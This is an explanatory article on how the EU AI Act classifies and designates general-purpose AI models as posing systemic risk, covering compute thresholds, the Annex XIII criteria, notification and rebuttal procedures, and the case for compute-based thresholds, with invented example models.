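# Qualitative and quantitative criteria for designating frontier AI models as posing systemic risk

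## What designation does and how the two kinds of criteria differ

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some laws place extra safety duties on the companies that develop them, and any such law needs criteria for which models it covers. A quantitative criterion is a fixed number, usually an amount of computation used in training. A qualitative criterion is a judgement, by an official or a panel of experts, about what a model can do, how widely people use it or what harm it might cause. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, uses both.

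Under the AI Act, extra duties apply to a new model if it has the legal status of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Classification means that a model has this status, however the model acquired it. Designation is narrower and means an authority's decision that a particular model belongs in the regulated class. In the EU, that authority is the European Commission. A model can also acquire the status without designation, by meeting a general condition in the law.

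### The duties that follow from classification

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. As a working guide, the European Commission looks for a model that was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

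Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page (the institute is a non-profit organisation that hosts a copy of the Act) lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
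- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay;
- to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can normally skip the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model is classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company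 with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

### Compute, capability and proxies

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers in the format computers typically use for fractions and very large values. A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP.

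The total covers all the work meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, not only the main training run, according to *Recital 111* in the Act's explanatory preamble. This work includes pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), generating synthetic data (training material that other software produces) and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour).

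A capability is something a model can do, such as writing working software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. Nobody can determine a model's capabilities by inspecting its files, and the risk it poses is even harder to observe. Lawmakers therefore often use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and attributes systemic risk to particularly high capabilities. A compute threshold therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate.

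A designation test can err by over-inclusion, which catches models that do not pose the risk, or by under-inclusion, which misses models that do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a test based only on compute can make both errors. It may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure, and it may catch compute-intensive models that society has hardly adopted. A regulator who lowers the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the regulator needs a proxy that correlates more closely with the risk.

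### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long described the choice between fixing a criterion beforehand and leaving it open as a choice between a rule and a standard. Legislators settle the content of a rule in advance, while an authority settles the content of a standard when applying it to a case. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides after the event what was unreasonable.

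In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two approaches. Rules typically take more effort to create because someone must determine beforehand where the line should run. Standards take more effort to use because the people subject to one must work out what it requires of them, and the authority must do similar work when it judges what they did. A rule therefore tends to require less effort overall when many similar cases come up, and a standard when cases are rare or so varied that most of the advance work would be wasted.

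Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each once, and n the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r). For example, if the rule costs 100 units more to write and 5 units less to apply each time, it is cheaper overall when applied more than 20 times.

This formula is hard to apply to frontier AI. Few models reach the frontier each year, which favors a standard. But n must count every developer who needs to know how a planned model would be classified, as well as the models an authority examines. R also recurs, because Recital 111 calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and each adjustment requires new work.

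Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This matters a great deal for safety duties, because testing or securing a model is most valuable before its release. His analysis assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge, but AI developers know far more about their own costs than regulators do, and a standard gives them some room to use that knowledge.

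*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates the distinction between when a law's content is decided and how detailed that content is. People who complain that rules catch the wrong cases are usually comparing a simple rule with a carefully applied standard. A legislator could also write a more complicated rule, such as one that combines a compute limit with test results and a user count. That rule would take more work to draft and check, but it might produce fewer errors.

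### Two distinctions that are easily confused

Arguments about AI thresholds tend to confuse two differences between criteria. One is whether a criterion is applied by measuring a number or by making a judgement. The other is whether it concerns inputs, mainly the compute and data that go into a model, or outcomes, which include the model's capability, its use and the harm it does or could do. A quantitative criterion can concern outcomes as well as inputs. This is easy to miss because the best-known number is a limit on compute, which makes "quantitative" seem to mean "based on compute" and makes outcomes seem to require judgement.

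| Criterion | Number or judgement | Input or outcome | When the fact can be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set number of FLOP | Number | Input | As an estimate before training, as a total after it |
| Benchmark score above a cut-off | Number | Outcome (capability) | After someone tests the trained model |
| Number of users above a set figure | Number | Outcome (use) | After release |
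| Expert finding that the model gives serious help towards a weapon | Judgement | Outcome (potential harm) | After expert testing |
| Official's view of the quality of the training data | Judgement | Input | Once the developer has assembled the data |

EU law already uses user counts in the Digital Services Act, which imposes systemic-risk duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They object that compute, an input, indicates little about how deeply a system is embedded in society. A regulator could partly meet this objection by counting users, which is also a quantitative criterion.

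An expert finding about weapons needs more interpretation. Both old and new models may contain some information useful to an attacker, so experts have to estimate how much more an attacker could achieve with a given model than without it, and then decide whether the difference is serious. A legislator can set the question in advance, but experts still have to judge each model individually.

Quantitative criteria still require judgement. Someone has to choose the benchmark and the passing score, and a model's result depends on elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability with suitable prompts, tools or further training. Qualitative assessments also often use numbers. Under Recital 111, the European Commission bases an individual designation on an overall assessment of factors such as the number of business and end users, the size or quality of the training data, the model's autonomy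 and the tools it can access. In guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". An official who weighs a user count together with such factors, without a cut-off, is applying a standard even though part of the evidence is numerical.

The last column of the table shows why a company cannot always predict whether a rule will cover its model. Even if legislators set a user limit years ahead, a developer will learn only after release whether its model has passed it. Of the three numbers in the table, compute is the one a developer largely controls and can estimate before training begins.

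### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The AI Act's two central terms, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, both concern outcomes. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, high-impact capabilities are those that equal or surpass what the "most advanced" general-purpose models have shown. Systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model and on one another's products. The impact may come from the model's reach, meaning how many people and businesses use it directly or through other products, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Compute appears later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* text, under which a model is presumed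 to have high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The definition of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, without fixing how many count as "most advanced". It specifies no task that a model must be able to perform and no level of danger. If a model equals the leaders in January and much stronger models appear by December, the definition, read literally, may no longer cover the January model, although it can do everything it could before and may have gained users. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". They add that the category becomes vague when progress slows and many models stand close together at the top. The Act's compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so someone has to keep it in line with the definition as the leading models change.

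The wording of Article 51 suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough by themselves to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues instead read the article together with the definition of systemic risk and conclude that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. Otherwise, they argue, a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk merely for being advanced.

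Hacker and colleagues also interpret a risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities when its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Help towards a chemical or biological weapon counts if frontier models add substantially to what an attacker could already do, but a grave risk that is about equally high in old and new models does not. A narrower reading, in which "specific" refers to whole categories of risk such as help with cyberattacks, would exclude almost everything, since older models pose risks in the same categories. A broader reading would cover any risk from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as producing text, and so would include large-scale discrimination and false statements. Hacker and colleagues would welcome that breadth but do not think the text supports it.

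They regard that last consequence as a fault in the law, and the facts seem to support them. Image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, on a large scale. They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the test for which models carry the extra duties. A compute limit or benchmark score could then be an openly practical choice, made to spare small companies, give developers a clear line or direct enforcement where it is most useful, and nobody would have to pretend that models below the line were safe.

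EU legislators instead addressed the image models through amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The amendments ban systems meant to generate such material, and systems that foreseeably generate it and lack adequate safeguards, regardless of the underlying model's capability. They do not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

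## How the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, in which case the classification applies without any decision by an official. The second is that the Commission has individually designated the model because it found equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Providers have the same duties in both cases. Article 52 sets out the procedure, including when a provider must notify the Commission, how it can contest the classification and when the Commission may reconsider a designation.

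The threshold of 10^25 FLOP belongs to the capability condition. Designation depends on official judgement, although many of the criteria for it are numbers.

### The capability condition

Article 51(1)(a) requires capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but it names no benchmark and sets no passing score. The European Commission can add these by delegated act, a binding measure that changes specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. As of July 2026, the article contained neither a benchmark nor a passing score. Compute is therefore the only measurement with a definite legal effect under Article 51, through the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP.

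The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The Commission needs only a compute figure, and the provider then has to show that the model is less capable than its strongest competitors. Otherwise, the Commission would have to test the model and those competitors, then show that the model matches their capabilities. Article 51 contains no converse presumption that a model trained with less compute lacks high-impact capabilities.

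In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider markets them under different names. Systemic-risk status therefore carries over from one of these versions to the next. A model that starts below the threshold can also cross it after release if its provider keeps training it.

### Notification within two weeks

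Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement.

The two-week notification period can begin before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that developers allocate computing resources before a large training run, so they can estimate the total compute in advance. A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission at that stage. The notification should give the amount of compute to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers with lower estimates should keep monitoring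 their compute during and after training.

Article 52 ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, not specifically to compute, but in practice the European Commission reads it more narrowly. Its guidelines recognise only two triggers unless a delegated act adds others. A provider must notify when its own model passes 10^25 FLOP, and a company must notify when it modifies someone else's high-impact model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

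If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the date the model met the capability condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by not notifying.

### How a provider can contest the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission requires any arguments against the presumption itself to "manifestly" call it into question. Some doubt about whether a model ranks among the leaders is unlikely to meet this high standard.

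A provider's most direct argument against classification is that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects providers to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. Providers can make these forecasts by training smaller models and extrapolating from their scores. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and context length (the amount of text it can take in at once). The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, the argument is therefore more likely to succeed for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with ten times as much.

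Providers may have to argue against classification before they have a finished model to test. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Commission can partly address this by considering new information that arrives after the notification, and by setting conditions in its decision for a later reassessment to allow for uncertainty, but it does not have to do either.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its decision either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, and contesting the status does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the capability condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

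After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection. It can also designate the model later under separate criteria.

### What a rebuttal may rely on

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that its model does not present systemic risks even though it is among the most advanced and meets the capability condition. The European Commission accepts that this is possible, but it does not let providers rely on their safeguards, which is the argument they would most naturally make. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that someone must keep assessing and mitigating, and the provider can use those safeguards to fulfil its duties.

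This position is reasonable because a model exempted for its safeguards would no longer be legally required to maintain them. The provider could later weaken them, and the Commission would depend on a new notification to find out. But the position also makes it hard to see which advanced models could ever qualify for the exception. Under the European Commission's FAQ, a model must present no systemic risks even without its safety and security measures. A model that matches the leading models in translation and general conversation, but is of little use to an attacker even with every filter removed, might qualify.

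The line between a characteristic of a model and a safeguard is not always clear. A developer might, for example, remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns how to work with dangerous viruses. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on capability, which suggests that the developer may rely on it. But the developer removed the papers for safety, and the guidelines exclude mitigations "already or planned to be implemented". The guidelines do not settle the point, but the developer can probably rely on the removal, because the finished model lacks the ability whatever the motive was.

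They also do not address a provider's argument that few people use its model. Article 52 refers to the model's "specific characteristics", and the number of customers is hardly a characteristic of the model itself. That number can also change within weeks.

### A model above the threshold

An invented language model, Alder, illustrates the procedure. Its developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token, training will take

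6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer completes this estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Its notification includes a forecast that Alder will score 60 percent on a set of benchmarks where the leading models score 90 percent, and a statement that Alder will have filters against dangerous requests. The Commission can consider the forecast but disregards the filters.

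Training begins in April and passes 10^25 FLOP in mid-June, about 70 percent of the way through. The duties for models with systemic risk apply from that day, although the Commission is still considering the arguments. In August the finished model scores 62 percent, and the developer sends the Commission the results. The Commission accepts the arguments on 20 September, and the duties end when it informs the developer, about three months after they began.

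A year later the developer trains Alder further, and its score rises to 88 percent. This is a substantial change in the facts behind the acceptance, so the developer has to notify again. Whether Alder now counts as one of the most advanced models depends on how much the leading models have improved in the meantime.

### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate models that the compute presumption misses. Under Article 52(4), it may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, but it does not have to designate every model that meets the criteria. When it designates a model this way, the duties begin only when it informs the provider.

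Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in full on its page *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

| Point | What the Commission must consider | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The number of parameters | A count |
| (b) | The quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | A count for size, a judgement for quality |
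| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or an indication from other variables such as the cost, duration or energy use of training | A measurement or estimate |
| (d) | The kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind | A description, compared with thresholds that the Annex does not supply |
| (e) | Benchmarks and other capability tests, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access | Test scores and judgement |
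| (f) | Whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach | A judgement, with a presumption from 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | The number of registered end-users | A count, with no cut-off |

Much of this supposedly qualitative list is quantitative. Point (c) is compute, even though designation is mainly meant to catch models below the compute threshold. Points (a), (b) and (c) also overlap, because parameters and training tokens largely determine compute. The qualitative element is mainly in how the Commission combines the evidence.

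The threshold of 10,000 business users has a weaker effect than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP is classified as posing systemic risk unless its provider rebuts the presumption. Reaching 10,000 business users establishes only a presumption about point (f), and the Commission must still consider the other criteria and decide whether to designate the model before the provider takes on the extra duties.

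The wording of point (f) also makes users hard to count. It refers to businesses to which the provider has made the model available, which may include customers who never use it. It also refers to registered users, but people who download an openly published model may not register with anyone. A freely downloadable model could therefore spread widely while staying far below the threshold for the presumption. The Commission could still consider the model's reach, but it would need other evidence.

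### What the criteria leave open

Annex XIII does not weight the criteria. It does not specify how many a model must meet, or whether a very high value on one can make up for low values on the others. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The Commission's remark that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" suggests that a single factor may decide the outcome, but the Commission does not explain when.

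For example, one model might do extremely well on difficult tests but have few customers, while another has mediocre scores and millions of users. Both could be candidates for designation, and the Annex does not rank one above the other. The Annex also does not state whether the Commission may rely on other facts, such as a series of serious incidents or a theft of the model's parameters. The Commission "shall take into account" the listed criteria, so it must consider all of them, but this wording does not clearly forbid it from considering others.

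Another difficulty is that point (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind of input and output. This seems to mean comparing an image model with the best image models, whereas the definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models of any type. The mention of biological sequences suggests that legislators had specialised science models in mind, such as the protein model ESM3. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only proteins may not be one.

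The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act, including by setting weights or cut-offs. Until it does, much depends on case-by-case decisions. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the regime as a whole builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into law instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. This flexibility is useful when a model poses a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also means that a company below the compute threshold cannot tell from the text whether its model counts as posing systemic risk.

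### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules. The panel has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms.

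The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name the provider's point of contact.

A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert before it can be issued, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take measures, such as requesting information or evaluating the model, or to close the case. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel answers. An alert therefore does not change a model's status, and the two-week limit applies to the AI Office's first response,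 not to a designation.

Article 51 allows designation after a qualified alert without specifying the ground for the alert, but Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete, identifiable risk. Read literally, Article 52(4) leaves out alerts in which the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, even though these are the alerts most closely connected to classification. This omission probably has little practical effect, because the Commission could respond to such an alert by designating the model on its own initiative.

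### Reassessment and the public list

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII must wait at least six months before requesting reassessment. Its request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Evidence that already existed but that the provider failed to present does not seem to qualify. The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If it does so and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

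This right does not extend to models that acquired the status through the capability condition, because Article 52(5) mentions only designations under Article 52(4). A provider that loses its case at notification therefore has no express right to request reassessment later, even if much stronger models have since appeared and its own no longer seems to meet the definition. The Commission is willing to set conditions for future reassessment, which may help some of these providers, but only if it includes them in its decision. It is odd that the Act gives a clearer way to lose the status to providers whose models the Commission designated individually than to those whose models fell under a general presumption.

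The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, covering both routes to that status, and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. A model's duties do not depend on its being listed. They begin when the model meets the capability condition or when the Commission informs the provider of a designation. Companies that build on other firms' models can use the list to check a model's status, but an unlisted model may still be subject to the extra duties, because its provider may have notified the Commission only recently and Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model.

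### A model below the threshold

Birch, another invented model, has 100 billion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its provider estimates the total before training, finds that it is below the threshold and does not notify the Commission. The provider releases Birch in February. By September the model has 14,000 registered business users in the EU and five million registered end-users. It can work with software tools for hours without supervision, and outside researchers find that it is close to the leading models at breaking into computer networks.

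On 1 October, 35 members of the scientific panel vote to issue a qualified alert about the risk of cyberattacks. The AI Office receives a complete alert that day, so it has until 15 October to respond. It decides to request documents from the provider and then evaluate the model.

Under the Annex XIII criteria, Birch's autonomy, tools and test results count in favour of designation, while its having fewer parameters and less compute than the leaders counts against it. Birch also has enough business users to trigger the presumption of high impact through reach. Its number of end-users looks large, but the Annex gives no figure to compare it with. The text allows an official either to treat the cyber results as decisive or to ask for evidence that Birch matches the leaders in more than one field.

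The Commission designates Birch and informs the provider on 1 February. The duties start that day, so the provider did not break the rules by failing to comply earlier. It can request reassessment from 1 August. By then, several new models have far surpassed Birch at cyberattacks. This counts as a new reason for reassessment, but a test result from the previous December does not. If the Commission reassesses Birch and confirms the designation on 1 October, the provider can ask again from 1 April.

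### Can a model below 10^25 FLOP meet the capability condition?

Birch's provider relied on the Commission's view that it had no duties until the model was designated, but the text of the Act makes this less certain. Classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and the provision does not mention compute. The presumption in Article 51(2) is one way to establish those capabilities, but in ordinary legal reasoning a fact can exist even when no presumption helps to prove it. On this reading, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the most capable models is classified as posing systemic risk at once, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

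The European Commission's documents partly support this reading. In its guidelines, the Commission describes the two conditions in Article 51 separately and says that a model has systemic-risk status as soon as it meets either. Yet the same guidelines require notification only for the compute triggers. In an FAQ, the Commission says more explicitly that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP need not notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. In another FAQ, on the guidelines, it calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition".

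The Commission's approach has practical advantages. A small developer cannot easily tell whether its model matches the most advanced ones when no official test exists and competitors keep their best results private. Fining a company for misjudging this would be harsh. The approach also gives designation a clear purpose, which is to deal with capable models below the threshold.

However, the literal reading seems stronger on the wording alone. If only compute could satisfy the capability condition, the condition's reference to indicators and benchmarks would have no effect until the Commission adopted a delegated act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. For now, providers can expect the Commission to follow them when it enforces the Act, so the dispute will matter mainly if the Commission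 changes its position or a case reaches the Court.

### Does systemic risk need separate proof?

A related dispute is whether a model that clearly has high-impact capabilities must also present systemic risk, as Article 3 defines it, to be classified. Hacker and colleagues hold that it must. Recital 111 suggests otherwise, because it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risks.

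Article 52 offers a way to reconcile the two positions, which differ largely over who bears the burden of proof. Under paragraph 2, a provider can escape the status by showing that its model presents no systemic risks even though it meets the capability condition. This exemption would make no sense if capability and systemic risk were the same thing, so Hacker and colleagues are right to distinguish them. But the Commission does not need to prove systemic risk before the duties apply. High-impact capabilities are enough unless the provider successfully shows that the model presents no such risk.

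The definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on "the Union market", which Hacker and colleagues say can be read in two ways. If the phrase covers only economic interests, a provider might argue that its model could harm people's rights or public debate but would hardly affect trade. They prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market what it is. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, but their reading fits the definition better because it expressly lists harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

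### Can reach alone justify designation?

The Commission may designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those in the capability condition. That condition describes only capabilities, so the Act gives no level of impact to compare a model against. Recital 111 seems to fill this gap by treating a model as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. On this reading, the Commission could designate an old and unremarkable model simply because thousands of businesses depend on it.

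The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues regard such capabilities as essential to systemic-risk status. If they are right, wide reach can make a risk from an advanced model significant, but it cannot replace advanced capabilities. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, which favours their view. However, their reading would mean that the words "or an impact" in Article 51 and the presumption for 10,000 business users add very little.

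One of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold is that it does not measure how widely people use a model. If reach is sufficient for designation, the Commission can already correct for this by adding a popular model from behind the frontier to the regulated class. Otherwise, legislators would have to change the definition first.

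## The case for fixed numerical thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that training compute is the most practical way to decide which models deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger. Developers can estimate it early, outsiders can check it, and small companies rarely use much of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out this case in detail, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues), published in a law journal, reaches similar conclusions. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

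### Estimating training compute

As a formula, the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter for each token is

C ≈ 6ND,

in which C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes during training. If the developer uses the same text twice, D includes it twice.

The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model reads a token and makes a prediction. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate values passed between layers.

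For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures roughly match two sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one used almost four times that amount. Both are below the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. Developers can also use the formula to calculate how much training would take a model over a threshold. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens.

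The formula is less exact for some designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters used for each token. The formula also omits some calculations that grow with the length of text the model reads at once.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 53,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in one week. Chips run below their maximum speed in real training, and at 40 percent of it, the same run would need about 13,000 chips for ten weeks. Someone who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore check a developer's figure without learning how the model works.

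People disagree about which compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and partly because developers may fine-tune one model many times and would have to recount each time. They add that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, but that figure is out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put all training after pre-training at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute.

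A model's legal status can depend on which stages of training the law counts. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is above a threshold of 10^26 if the law counts both stages, but not if it counts only pre-training.

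Heim and Koessler think such details matter little, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a disagreement of 20 percent equals about seven weeks of growth. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants to sort models roughly, but not for a company whose model is close to the threshold.

### From compute to capability

The most important claim in the case for compute is that it tracks capability. Heim and Koessler also think it is perhaps the most controversial. Their evidence is a set of scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. These laws relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training or test data. In a simple version,

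L = aC^(−b),

where L is the loss and researchers choose the constants a and b to fit their data. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks such as programming. These abilities can help attackers as well as ordinary users. More people are also likely to use more capable models and to depend on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage.

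None of these links is exact. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. These weaknesses compound. If compute correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk at 0.9 each, and the errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.9^3, or about 0.73. The real correlations are unknown, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

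They expected any further weakening of the link to be gradual. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that newer training methods have already weakened it a good deal.

### Why supporters prefer compute to other numbers

Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and they already do so for their own budgets, because large runs can need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A developer that knows its model will cross a compute threshold can secure its computers before there is a valuable model to steal. Thresholds based on benchmark scores or user counts don't allow this, because neither can be measured until the model exists.

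Other technical numbers, such as parameter count, are easier to change without changing the model's abilities. A developer can prune a model by removing parameters that contribute little, while keeping most of its performance. A mixture-of-experts design can also add many parameters without a matching rise in capability.

Some researchers propose a measure called effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a new run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 in terms of the older algorithms. This would keep a threshold closer to a fixed level of performance. But the measure requires a performance test to define "twice as efficient", and researchers have not agreed on one. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

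Outsiders can check compute more easily than capability. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which bill by chip-hours and could confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model or its training data. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres. Pistillo and colleagues accept that enforcement needs more than developers' own reports and mention proposals to build verification into the chips themselves. They also point out that the industry still has no standard for measuring and reporting compute.

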